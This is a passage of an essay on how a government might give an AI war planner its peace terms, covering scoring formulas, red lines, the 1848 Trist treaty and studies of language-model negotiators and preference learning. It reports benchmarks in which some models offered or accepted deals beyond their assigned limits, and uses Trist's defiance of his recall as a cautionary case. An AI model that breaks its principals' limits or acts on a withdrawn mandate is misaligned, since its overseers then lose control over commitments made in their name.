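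Raiffa told a State Department conference in 1983 that Ellsworth Bunker, the American negotiator, probably spent 95% of his effort on conflicts within his own government. The talk appears in Bendahmane and McDonald's *International Negotiation* (1984). Raiffa was unsure whether a government should settle such conflicts before negotiations begin. Doing so makes the negotiations more efficient, but the internal compromise can leave the negotiator with no flexibility. A government that gave its AI planner one set of weights would face the same tradeoff.

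The tanker case is the best evidence that the method helps. In 1978 an American team had little time to prepare for an international conference on tanker safety and pollution, which was to consider many complex and disputed measures. Ulvila and Snider's *Negotiation of International Oil Tanker Standards* (1980) reports that analysts and negotiators built a scoring model that included the views of many countries, and refined it as they prepared. The model helped the team find a compromise very similar to the one the conference adopted. The negotiators also used it to evaluate proposals, anticipate other countries' positions and explain themselves to interested groups at home.

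None of those uses required the model to determine when to walk away. The negotiators could overrule a score that looked wrong, and in all three cases the United States could accept the status quo if the talks failed. A war planner's formula is harder to get right because it needs a floor, and an error of a few points near that floor can lead to a needless offensive. There is also little experience to learn from. Spector notes that international negotiators usually had only their wits, their instructions and minimal background information, and he calls this kind of model a static snapshot of a negotiation.

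### Turning stated preferences into scores

Leaders may prefer to describe their priorities in words and leave the arithmetic to staff or to the planner. Experiments suggest that human agents make many errors when they turn such descriptions into numbers. In 2015 and 2016, students from eight countries used Inspire, an online negotiation system, to work out a contract between a musician and a broadcasting company. Each student acted for one side, the principal, and received a description of its priorities in words. Circles in one experiment and bars in the other showed how much each issue and option mattered. The students then divided 100 points among the four issues and scored the options within each, much as A's staff did above.

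The researchers checked whether the students had at least ranked the issues and options in the right order. This needed no calculation, since a bigger circle meant a higher score. Of the 335 students who acted for the musician, only about 22% got every ranking right. Students had the most trouble with the weights, with 34.5% ranking the issues correctly when they saw circles and 28% when they saw bars. Between 70% and 80% correctly ranked the options on issues where more was always better or always worse. Fewer students correctly ranked the options for the number of songs, where the musician preferred 14 to either 11 or 15.

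Some of these errors may have come from the design. Two of the issues were equally important, which students may not have expected. The scoring screen also listed the last two issues in a different order from the description. The students were working for a course grade, and diplomatic staff with more at stake would probably take more care.

In an earlier Inspire experiment, agents who worked only from words and pictures scored their final agreements too high about as often as too low, and their errors had a standard deviation of about 15 points out of 100. If a planner's scores had the same scatter around the leaders' true ones, it would wrongly reject X, which is 5 points above the floor, about 37% of the time, and Z, which is 10 points above, about 26% of the time.

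Agents with the system's analytical tools reached better agreements than agents without them, but only when the principal had supplied numbers. An AI planner would make fewer mistakes than a student when copying figures or sorting a list. But if a president says only that the guarantee matters "much more" than the prisoners, even a perfect reader has to guess whether that means 35 to 15 or 60 to 15.

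### Red lines and sacred values

A scoring formula lets gains on some issues offset a loss on another, which does not suit a red line such as A's refusal to allow foreign bases in the province. The staff might add "no foreign bases" to the formula and give it 60 of the 100 points. If the floor stays at 50, no settlement that allows bases can pass, since everything else adds up to only 40. But a settlement that bars the bases and gives A nothing else would score 60 and pass. It is safer for the planner to check the red lines first and score only the settlements that cross none of them.

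Psychologists have found that many people reason this way. Philip Tetlock studied what he called *sacred values*, which people refuse to weigh against money or other ordinary goods, and found that merely proposing such a trade can cause outrage. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested the idea with Israeli settlers and Palestinians in a 2007 paper. They described hypothetical peace deals that required people to give up something such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who considered the issue sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Opposition fell when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

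This is a problem for the additive formula even without an absolute red line. Adding compensation can only raise a settlement's score, but these respondents thought it made the settlement worse. A planner using the formula might add money to improve an offer and make it impossible for its own leaders to sign. However, the surveys measured how members of the public felt about imaginary deals, and leaders facing a real offer and the consequences of refusing it may choose differently.

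The history of the Arab-Israeli conflict suggests that leaders sometimes abandon their red lines. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, had vowed to keep the Israeli settlements in Sinai. At Camp David in 1978, he agreed to let parliament decide whether to remove them, and Israel removed them by 1982 under its peace treaty with Egypt. A planner that had recorded keeping the settlements as a red line in 1977 would have rejected the treaty.

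Part of the change between those dates came from something few staffs would have put in a formula. Harold Saunders, an American official who worked on the Camp David talks, discussed President Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem at the conference that Bendahmane and McDonald report. The terms Sadat brought were unacceptable to Israel, including an independent Palestinian state and Arab sovereignty in East Jerusalem. Israelis still responded warmly, because he told them that Egypt accepted them as a people and as a Jewish state. A formula that listed only borders, forces and sovereignty would have given his visit no value.

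Some red lines are also narrower than they sound. At the end of the 1973 war, Israeli troops surrounded an Egyptian army that needed food and medicine, and both governments wanted control of the supply road. Bendahmane and McDonald include an account of how Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, approached the dispute. Israel needed to be sure that no military supplies got through, while Egypt needed to avoid the appearance of Israeli control. The agreement put United Nations checkpoints on the road and let Israeli officers help inspect the cargo at the far end. If each side's formula had treated "control of the road" as a yes-or-no item, it could not have represented that settlement.

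These cases suggest that a planner should treat a red line as a reason to consult its leaders, and bring them an offer that crosses one if its other terms are exceptionally good. The leaders could still refuse, and the planner would never accept such an offer itself. Because the cases come from a peace that succeeded, they don't prove that every red line will eventually move.

### Whether AI agents keep to a numerical limit

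People don't always obey even a simple floor. Raiffa ran a classroom exercise in which students selling a house had confidential instructions not to accept less than $300,000. Some settled for $275,000. He attributed this to misunderstanding, and told the conference that people will misinterpret instructions however clear they are.

AI agents seem to do better when they receive the limit as a single number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 language models on TERMS-Bench, a set of simulated price negotiations. Each model acted as a buyer or seller in 1,800 negotiations, with a private price limit it was not allowed to break. The other party was a program with its own limit, hidden from the model. In 600 of the negotiations, no price satisfied both limits, so the model could reach a deal only by breaking its own.

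Twelve of the 13 models never did so. The other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made a bad deal in one in 600 of those cases (0.17%). A broader measure of serious violations also included offers beyond the model's limit, prices outside the permitted range and invalid moves. Seven models had none, and the other six had rates between 0.06% and 2.06%. GLM-5.1, for example, sometimes offered terms beyond its limit when no deal was possible, but it never closed a bad deal. In a war, such an offer could do damage even if the enemy refused it, because it would reveal how far A might go.

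A model can obey its limit and still negotiate badly. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the test, never broke its limit but reached agreement in only 52% of the negotiations where a deal was possible. A war planner with that record would keep fighting in almost half the cases where peace was possible. The other models reached agreement at least 95% of the time, but their average share of the gains ranged from 52% to 69%. All 13 models also got slightly worse terms when the other party's messages gave honest clues about its attitude. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led the models to concede too much.

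In one part of the study, the models had to consider a whole business, where the profit from a deal depended on resale value, delivery cost, overheads and number of units as well as price. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of its deals in this part. A likely reason is that the models now had to calculate the break-even price.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts, each covering a quantity and a total payment. They told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money and gave them the payoff formulas, but not the worst acceptable payment, so each agent had to work that out for every offer.

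In the 2,160 negotiations where each model faced a copy of itself, the three flagship models never agreed to a loss-making contract. The rate of such agreements was 0.6% for mid-tier models and 19.2% for the weakest tier. Within that tier, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Of these three, only Gemini-2.5-Flash can reason, meaning work through intermediate steps before it answers. The other two were also the oldest models, so the study can't show that reasoning alone made the difference.

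Of the 138 bad contracts, 109 were buyers' mistakes about revenue and 29 were sellers' mistakes about cost. Sellers had the easier calculation. Each unit cost 30 to make, so they needed at least 1,800 for 60 units. Buyers could resell each unit for 60 but did not know how many customers would come. A buyer who expected demand of about 40 units, give or take 10, could expect to sell just under 40 of the 60 and should pay at most about 2,400. A buyer who forgot about the unsold units would set the limit at 3,600.

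A war planner that has to compute the value of fighting on is in the buyer's position, but with far less certainty about the odds. The flagship models' clean record is encouraging, but their instructions supplied every probability. There were also exceptions when different companies' flagships negotiated with each other. Three of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

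Other numbers in the instructions affected how much an agent gained beyond its limit. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side's payoff would shrink with every round of delay. Buyers got about 71% of the gains when they were much more patient than the seller, and about 40% when the seller was much more patient. These settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A government that carefully specified its planner's floor but not how urgently it wanted peace would leave much of the outcome to the planner's own assumptions.

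For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable. A government could similarly use a few lines of ordinary code to compute a settlement's score and block anything below 50. But if the staff had recorded the weights as 65, 20 and 15, the check would pass W with a score of 54.

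## Ranked lists and sets of acceptable settlements

If A's leaders had seen settlement W, with 60% of the province but no guarantee, they could have refused it whatever weights the staff had recorded for them. This suggests that leaders could instead instruct the planner by sorting specific settlements into those they would sign and those they would fight on to avoid. They wouldn't have to say how much land a guarantee is worth or put a number on the value of fighting on. But the staff can't show them every possible settlement, so the planner needs a way to extend their judgments to offers they haven't seen.

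### The dominance rule

The safest way to classify settlements uses only the direction in which each issue gets better for A. The planner accepts any settlement that is at least as good on every issue as one the leaders accepted. It rejects any settlement that is no better on any issue than one they rejected. All other settlements are undecided, and the planner has to ask the leaders about them.

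Suppose the leaders accept X and reject W and Y.

| Settlement | A's share of the province | Guarantee | Prisoners returned | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | Full | No | Accept | The leaders accepted it |
| W | 0.6 | None | Yes | Reject | The leaders rejected it |
| Y | 0.8 | None | No | Reject | The leaders rejected it |
| New offer | 0.5 | Full | No | Accept | X with more land |
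| New offer | 0.5 | None | Yes | Reject | W with less land |
| Z | 0.2 | Full | Yes | Undecided | Less land than X, but the prisoners come home |

Z is undecided because the three verdicts don't show whether the prisoners are worth a fifth of the province. With only three issues, though, the three verdicts still decide 65% of all possible settlements, assuming that every share of the province is equally likely and that the guarantee and the prisoners each have a 50% chance of being included. A verdict on Z would raise that to 70% if Z is accepted and 75% if it is rejected.

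Leaders can still give a wrong verdict when they are tired or rushed. The staff can catch some of these mistakes by looking for contradictions, such as accepting one settlement but rejecting another that is better on every issue.

### Why undecided settlements multiply

When territory is the only issue, one of any two settlements is always at least as good as the other. But if n issues vary independently, the chance that one of two random settlements is at least as good as the other on every issue is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, ignoring ties. That is 50% for two issues, 25% for three, and about 0.2% for ten, the number of issues the Americans weighed in the Panama Canal talks.

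Choosing the questions well reduces the number of settlements the leaders must judge, but many can remain. Suppose A either wins or loses each of ten issues. There are 252 settlements in which A wins exactly five, and none of them is at least as good as another on all ten. If the leaders reject every settlement with four wins and accept every one with six, they have to judge each of the 252 separately. An additive scoring formula would need only ten weights and a minimum acceptable score. A planner can shorten the task by asking only about settlements that the enemy might agree to.

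The dominance rule makes weaker assumptions than the formula. It still works if land without a guarantee is worth only half as much, because more land is better than less. But it fails when more of something can be worse, as it was for the musician who preferred 14 songs to 15, and for the survey respondents who were angrier about a deal once it included money. It also requires settlements to cover the same issues. If B offers X with an added clause on fishing rights, the planner can't treat the offer as X unless it knows the clause doesn't harm A.

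Verdicts also go out of date, but predictably. If the leaders' values stay the same but they come to expect more from the war, the settlements they rejected stay rejected and the ones they accepted need review. With the true weights, for example, a rise in the floor from 50 to 57 would make X, which scores 55, unacceptable. If the war goes badly and they come to expect less, the settlements they accepted stay acceptable and the ones they rejected need review.

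### Nicholas Trist and the treaty with Mexico

President James Polk had to take such a second look in February 1848, when he received a treaty that matched terms he had approved ten months earlier. The United States had been at war with Mexico since May 1846. On 10 April 1847, after news of victories at Buena Vista and Veracruz, Polk told his cabinet that he wanted a negotiator to travel with the army. They chose Nicholas Trist, the chief clerk of the State Department. *Scott at Puebla*, a chapter of George Rives's history of the two countries, describes the plan. Trist would carry a finished draft treaty, which he could sign if Mexico accepted it. If Mexico wanted to bargain, he was to report home, and Secretary of State James Buchanan would take over.

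Buchanan wanted to pay Mexico no more than $15 million, but Polk was willing to pay $30 million rather than fail to get a treaty. The instructions of 15 April set a separate ceiling for each of four packages of land and rights. *El Tratado de Paz*, a chapter of a Mexican history of the war, lists the ceilings.

| What the United States would get, besides a border on the Rio Grande | Most that Trist could pay |
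|---|---|
| New Mexico, Upper California, Lower California, and transit across the Isthmus of Tehuantepec | $30 million |
| New Mexico, Upper California and Lower California | $25 million |
| New Mexico, Upper California and the transit right | $25 million |
| New Mexico and Upper California | $20 million |

The Rio Grande border, New Mexico and Upper California were indispensable, and Trist could not pay more than $20 million for them alone. He could change or omit everything else in the draft if he had to. In June, Buchanan added another indispensable term, exempting goods imported during the American occupation from new Mexican duties. In July, he asked for changes to the border, partly to secure a railway route along the Gila River, but told Trist they were not essential.

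Each ceiling marks an edge of the acceptable set, and the dominance rule adds every cheaper deal for the same land, since Trist could accept those too. The ceilings fit a formula of $20 million for the essentials plus $5 million for each extra. Four packages were enough to define the set because so few terms varied.

But Polk did not always prefer more land. Early in 1847, he told Senator John Crittenden that he did not want southern territory beyond New Mexico and California, because a quarrel over slavery there might endanger the Union. Robert Walker, the treasury secretary, wanted a border much further south. If Mexico had also offered Chihuahua and Sonora, a planner using the dominance rule would have accepted land that Polk did not want.

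The government was less clear about who could stop the fighting. Its orders to General Winfield Scott, the army's commander, led him to think Trist would decide when to suspend hostilities. In a letter that Bosch García (2016) reprints, Scott replied that an armistice was a military question and that the secretary of war was trying to degrade him. A list of acceptable peace terms doesn't settle who may order a ceasefire during the talks.

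A first round of talks failed in September, and on 6 October Buchanan ordered Trist home. According to *El Tratado de Paz*, Buchanan wrote in the dispatch that Polk had considered changing at least the sums of money in the instructions after another victory in April, but had left them alone. Future terms would depend on the course of the war and on what further fighting cost the United States. The recall was partly a bargaining move, since Polk later told the Senate that Trist's presence had encouraged false hopes in Mexico and that recalling him would show that there was no better offer to come.

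In early December, Trist decided to stay and negotiate anyway. Mexico's commissioners had instructions to take no less than $30 million, and Trist could pay at most $20 million for the land he was seeking, so the two sides' instructions left no zone of agreement. In mid-January, Mexico's new foreign minister repeated the figure of $30 million and said that it should rise if the fighting continued. Yet the commissioners signed at Guadalupe Hidalgo on 2 February for $15 million. An American planner that had read their instructions and treated $30 million as Mexico's real minimum would have wrongly ruled out negotiation.

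Manuel de la Peña y Peña, the previous foreign minister, had also privately advised the Mexican commissioners to respond to any difficulty by pausing, reporting it and proposing a way round it, rather than breaking off the talks. An AI war planner could do the same with undecided settlements.

Even the term "Upper California" was unclear. On 4 January, Trist and the commissioners studied maps and agreed that the port of San Diego belonged to Lower California, so the next day Trist offered a border that left the port to Mexico. He withdrew the offer two days later, after finding that Alexander von Humboldt and other geographers placed the port in Upper California. The final treaty put the border one marine league south of the port and included a 1782 plan of the port as an attachment.

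The treaty gave the United States the essential land and neither of the extras, for $5 million less than the ceiling. Polk's report to Congress that July, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Message from the President of the United States*, lists the payments as $3 million at once and the rest in four yearly instalments. The United States also took over its citizens' claims against Mexico, as the draft had provided. But Article 10, on Mexican land grants, had no basis in Trist's instructions, and Polk objected to it. The dominance rule did not settle whether the treaty was acceptable, because the treaty was better than an approved package on price but worse on land grants. Polk recommended that the Senate remove the article, and it did.

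By then the victories had raised Polk's hopes and his demands. *Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo*, an official edition with long historical notes, quotes his diary for that February. If the treaty were still to be made, he wrote, he would demand more territory, perhaps as far as the Sierra Madre. He doubted that Mexico would ever agree to this higher target, and his reservation point had apparently not risen above the old terms. One house of Congress opposed him, and he feared that if he refused the treaty, Congress would stop providing men and money. The army would then waste away, and he might lose even New Mexico and Upper California.

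The written instructions also made the treaty harder to refuse. Polk noted that he did not see how his administration could be sustained if he rejected his own terms of the previous April. *The United States and Mexico* points out that he was now urging terms he had called inadequate three months before. Four cabinet members advised him to accept the treaty and two to reject it. One of the two was Buchanan, who had wanted to pay at most $15 million and now opposed a treaty at that price. The Senate then requested and received Trist's correspondence. Leaders who give a planner a written acceptable set should expect other people to read it one day, which makes it harder to refuse an offer in the set.

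The Senate's foreign relations committee first planned to recommend rejecting the treaty because Trist had lost his authority. Polk replied that sending new commissioners to renegotiate the same treaty would be "worse than an idle ceremony". On 10 March the Senate approved the treaty by 38 votes to 14, after defeating some amendments to take more land and others to take less.

The April list predicted fairly well what Polk would accept ten months later, even though American troops had captured Mexico City in between. This is only one case, and a president with a friendlier Congress might have held out for the Sierra Madre. An AI planner also should not copy Trist, who ignored an order to stop. His treaty was tolerable because it bound nobody until the president and the Senate approved it. A planner's mandate is what it may propose or accept without asking its principals, the people it acts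 for. If they withdraw it, the planner can still report an offer that fits the old list and let them decide.

### Filling the gaps in a ranking

A ranked list puts settlements in order of preference, with a line between the acceptable and the unacceptable. The line falls where the leaders would place "fight on" if it were another entry. A's leaders would rank the four settlements Z, X, W, Y, with the line between X and W. If the floor rises from 50 to 57, the order stays the same and the leaders only have to move the line up to between Z and X. Unlike a bare set, a ranked list also helps the planner choose which acceptable settlement to pursue first.

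To place an offer that isn't on the list, a planner can look for weights that would produce the leaders' order, but often many sets of weights would. Weights of 60 for the province, 27 for the guarantee and 13 for the prisoners give the order Z, X, W, Y, and so do weights of 30, 40 and 30. Suppose B offers the whole province with no guarantee and no prisoners. This offer scores 60 with the first weights, which beats all four settlements on the list, but only 30 with the second, which puts it below W, a settlement the leaders have rejected. The ranking does exclude the staff's mistaken weights of 65, 20 and 15, which would put W first.

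The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest between negotiating programs, took up this problem in 2019. In earlier years the organisers had given each program its user's exact scoring formula. According to ANAC's *CFP* (2019), the call for participants, the 2019 programs would receive only a ranking of a limited number of possible agreements. The organisers generated each ranking from a hidden additive formula, then used the formula to score any deal the program reached. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest and its results.

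The leading programs filled the gaps by estimating the hidden formula. SAGA used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a pool of candidate formulas and keeps those whose rankings best match the one it received. The program winkyAgent adjusted its formula step by step to reduce its errors. AgentGG used statistics on how often different terms appeared. It won the main prize with an average score for its user of 0.76 out of 1, while the weakest of the 21 programs averaged 0.32. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) reports that a later program, ANESIA, did better than agents from the 2019 contest, partly because it estimated its user's and its opponent's preferences well.

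Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that a program can reconstruct enough of a user's preferences from a partial ranking. This offers war planners limited reassurance. The hidden preference formulas were all additive, so a program that assumed an additive formula was always right about that, but real leaders' preferences may not be additive. The published results are also averages, so they don't show how often a program agreed to something its user would have refused.

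For 2020, the organisers announced a rule closer to a planner's situation. Programs would start with very little preference data and could ask for more, but each request would carry a penalty. Leaders' time is scarce too, so a planner should ask first about undecided settlements that the enemy is likely to offer. For example, if B is about to propose Z, the planner should ask about Z before asking about the offer of the whole province with nothing else.

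### Planning to land inside a set

Once a program has estimated a scoring formula, it usually tries to get a high score, which is risky when the formula is wrong because the highest-scoring plan may be an extreme one that exploits the error. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a planner that instead aims for any result within a set of acceptable outcomes.

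The planner's users choose several measures, such as A's share of the province and the number of deaths, and specify which combinations of totals are acceptable. Dima and colleagues call these combinations an aspiration set, for example "between 50% and 60% of the province, with no more than 10,000 deaths". The planner never combines the measures into a single score, but it needs a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result.

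The planner first works backwards through the model to find which average results it could achieve from each situation. Then, as it acts, it carries the target forward, adjusting it at each step so that the target stays achievable.

Suppose the only measure is A's share of the province and the target is an average between 0.50 and 0.60. Talks could bring an average of 0.25 to 0.45, and an offensive could bring 0.70 to 0.90, so neither meets the target alone. The planner can aim for 0.30 to 0.40 from talks and 0.70 to 0.80 from an offensive, and toss a coin to choose between them. The overall average is then between 0.50 and 0.60.

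If the coin toss selects the offensive, the planner must set a new target for each result. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, with averages of 0.90 to 1.00 achievable after success and 0.50 to 0.80 after failure. The midpoint of the current target, 0.75, lies a quarter of the way along the offensive's range, so the planner centres each new target a quarter of the way along the range for that result, at 0.925 after success and 0.575 after failure. It keeps the old target's width unless the new target would then extend outside the achievable range, in which case it narrows the target to fit. The new targets are 0.90 to 0.95 after success and 0.525 to 0.625 after failure, and their average lies between 0.70 and 0.80, as before.

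Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the original target on average, provided the target was achievable. Many actions usually satisfy it, so the planner can choose among them for safety, for instance by favouring actions that human planners usually take or by avoiding situations in which a malfunction could cause great disorder.

But a government fights a given war only once. In the example, talks bring an average of at most 0.40 and a successful offensive at least 0.90, both outside the range the leaders asked for. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the results less variable. Their method also lets leaders set targets for probabilities, such as at least a 90% chance that the war ends on acceptable terms, if any plan can achieve that.

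The set also has to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable results is acceptable too. A's leaders might break this condition by accepting 40% of the province with a full guarantee, or all of it with none, but refusing 70% with a weak guarantee that nobody believes. The model must also be finite, with known probabilities and no way back to an earlier situation. Including the date in each situation would meet the last condition. Known probabilities are harder to provide, because in a war they are rough guesses, and the enemy can make them wrong by changing its plans. Dima and colleagues ran their numerical experiments on random artificial problems with ten steps and two possible actions at each, which are far simpler than any campaign.

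## Preferences learned from a leader's words and choices

Scoring formulas, ranked lists and aspiration sets all require leaders to describe what they would accept. A learned preference model could spare them much of that work. This statistical model estimates a leader's preferences from past decisions, speeches and documents, or from quick answers to questions from the staff. The planner would use the model to assess each new offer.

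### How a model learns preferences

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone values by searching for a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that explains their decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a system learns to act so as to score well. To apply the inverse method to A's president, the staff would list the options available in an earlier crisis and estimate where each would have led. The algorithm would then try different weights for land, deaths and money, and keep those that make the president's actual choices likely. This requires an assumption about how people choose, commonly that they are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones.

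One approach gives a language model the leader's speeches and documents and has it answer questions as the leader would. Another uses the language model only to identify signs of preference in the text, and a separate statistical procedure estimates the preferences. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) does this with negotiators' dialogue, updating the estimates as the talks continue.

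The simplest evidence to analyse is a comparison. The staff show the leaders two settlements and ask which they prefer. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, every settlement has a hidden score, and the chance that the leaders choose settlement i over settlement j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores and τ is the noise scale, which measures how erratic the answers are. With their true weights, A's leaders score settlement Z at 60 and W at 45. If the noise scale is 10, the model expects them to choose Z with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the leaders' actual answers most probable. It is a form of logistic regression, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains.

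### Why comparing settlements does not locate the floor

If we add 20 to every score, Z has 80 and W has 65. The difference is still 15, so the model still expects the leaders to choose Z 82% of the time. The differences and predictions for every other pair also stay the same. But with the floor at 50, W and Y are unacceptable under the original scores, while all four settlements are acceptable under the raised scores. The staff cannot tell which set of scores is right from comparisons between settlements, however many they collect.

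Statisticians usually handle this by fixing the scores by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires them to add up to zero. That is harmless when the aim is to find the best item. But a war planner also has to know when to stop fighting, and a score of zero under this convention only means that a settlement is average for the list.

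The remedy is to include continued fighting as one of the options. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies a similar remedy to language models, which often write several answers and keep the one with the highest learned score. That answer may only be the least bad. Rho and Lee let the people who judged the answers reject all of them, and set the score of rejection at zero, so that any answer with a positive score counts as acceptable. In their experiments, which included a task based on film reviews, this cut the number of unacceptable answers accepted by 70%. Without the rejection option, such failures more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. A planner that drafts 32 settlements and recommends the highest-scoring one could likewise recommend a settlement that its leaders consider worse than war.

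The table shows how often A's leaders should choose each settlement over fighting on, with a noise scale of 10.

| Settlement | Score | Chosen if fighting on is worth 50 | Chosen if fighting on is worth 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 60 | 73% | 57% |
| X | 55 | 62% | 45% |
| W | 45 | 38% | 23% |
| Y | 40 | 27% | 15% |

The two columns differ only in what the leaders believe about the war that day. As with a stated floor, the staff should record the forecast each answer was based on, or the model will average answers from good and bad weeks.

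Those beliefs may come from an AI system. Tomazin (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, reports that an official told *Time* that President Trump had asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans might react to the capture of their leader, Nicolás Maduro. Grok predicted that many would welcome his fall, and weeks later Trump ordered the operation. The account doesn't prove that the forecast changed his decision. But if a planner told A's president that victory was near, and he then refused an offer, a planner that recorded the refusal as a preference would be learning from its own forecast. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns of a related loop, in which AI repeats leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

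The staff can also move the estimated floor by accident when they balance the dataset. Suppose the leaders choose fighting on in 80% of the questions, and the staff follow the common practice of discarding enough of those answers to leave an even split. This multiplies the apparent odds of acceptance by four. With a noise scale of 10, every settlement then looks about 14 points better relative to fighting on than it is, so W, which is 5 points below the floor, appears to be 9 points above it. Rho and Lee warn against this kind of rebalancing for the same reason.

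### Decisions fit many combinations of values and mistakes

Past decisions avoid some of these problems because a leader who kept fighting actually compared an offer with war. But the decision reveals the leader's values only if the leader didn't make a mistake, or if the model correctly accounts for the mistake.

Suppose A's president refused half of a disputed territory in an earlier war, when the true chance of winning was 0.6. The president may have cared little about losses, so that cA was 0.05, and correctly judged the floor to be 0.55. Or cA may have been 0.15, which put the true floor at 0.45, but the president overestimated the chance of winning at 0.7 and so judged the floor to be 0.55. Both explanations fit the refusal. If B now repeats the offer and the planner correctly estimates p at 0.6, the planner should refuse if the president cares little about losses and accept if the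 president had been too optimistic.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the difficulty is general. It treats a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a decision procedure, which turns the reward function into actions and contains the person's errors and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observations wouldn't reveal which reward function is the person's own, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

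Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, also fails to identify what the president wanted. One very simple explanation is that every decision was exactly what the president wanted, so none was a mistake. Another is that the president wanted nothing and acted out of habit. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the president has the reverse goals and gets every decision backwards. For example, the record of a president who won a war is also consistent with a president who was trying to lose it.

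Nobody would believe that of a real president, because people share assumptions about one another, such as that leaders usually dislike losing soldiers. Engineers can build these assumptions into a model. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions* and show that observation alone can't supply them. So the theorem rules out only learning without assumptions. But such assumptions exclude absurd explanations more easily than they decide between two ordinary ones, as in the case of the refused offer. To decide that case, the planner would need evidence of what the president believed at the time, such as an intelligence estimate or the minutes of a cabinet meeting.

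The usual assumption of noisy rationality treats errors as random, so it can't account for a consistent bias. If a president refuses settlements because of overconfidence in every war, a model based on this assumption will wrongly estimate that the president doesn't mind losses. Researchers have built models that estimate a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's goals. These models can work well when the person's bias is one the researchers included.

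Even if the decisions were unbiased, there would be too few of them, because few leaders end more than one war. X is 5 points above the floor, so with a noise scale of 10 the leaders would choose it over war 62% of the time. The model would need about 67 independent decisions to put that share two standard errors above one half and so distinguish it from a coin toss.

Decisions from different wars, or from different leaders, are also hard to pool because they may not share a common scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare poems only with poems and computer code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. Similarly, a president's choices in a fishing dispute and in a border war can each be consistent without showing how much fishing access the president would give up to keep a village. The staff would need some decisions, or questions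 put to the president, that link the two disputes.

### What speeches and documents reveal

Leaders produce far more words than decisions. But learning preferences from those words requires assuming that they express what the leader would accept, and public demands are partly bluff. Suppose A's president gives 65% of every speech about the war to the province, 20% to the guarantee and 15% to the prisoners. A model that measured importance by speaking time would assign weights of 65, 20 and 15, the same mistaken weights that led the planner to accept W and Y and refuse X and Z.

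Official documents pose a further problem because many people draft them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends on whose answers the dataset contains and how the method combines them. So a model trained on a government's papers could learn the preferences of whichever ministry wrote the most of them.

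The best test on real politicians is *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025), in which Helm, Chen and colleagues collected more than 3 million posts that members had published on Twitter, now X, since 2011. For each of 13 bills, they wrote 20 questions and had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, answer as each member, with one of that member's relevant posts as a guide. They then used the answers to place members on a map and predicted each member's vote from the votes of nearby colleagues. The median accuracy was 87%, compared with 62% for a map made from the real posts.

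This is good evidence that a language model can extract political positions from public statements, but it is less relevant to estimating a leader's floor. The method used other members' votes on the same bill, and no comparable votes exist for a president deciding whether to end a war. It also sometimes did worse than predicting that members would vote with their party. Helm and colleagues suggest that some members may have put party loyalty above their own policy preference when voting on a large pandemic relief bill. Roll-call votes are public, so the study couldn't test whether a politician's public statements reveal what they would accept in private.

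European results are similar. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave language models short profiles of individual members and the debates before each vote. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that this simulation scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The models leaned towards the centre-left in their predictions and in how well they stayed in character. A leaning that lowers accuracy by a few points across hundreds of votes could matter much more when predicting how one nationalist leader would respond to one offer of land. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) asks models to vote at the United Nations as the representative of a country, which tests knowledge of states' positions more than knowledge of any leader's.

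In *Has China cloned your congressman?*, Garely concedes that a model of a politician built from public data will copy the image that the politician and advisers have manufactured. He replies that the model needs only to predict the politician slightly better than a lobbyist or diplomat could. That standard is reasonable for someone preparing for a meeting, but too low for a planner deciding whether to refuse a ceasefire, because a model that is right slightly more often than a diplomat still gives many wrong answers.

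### Answers that depend on the question

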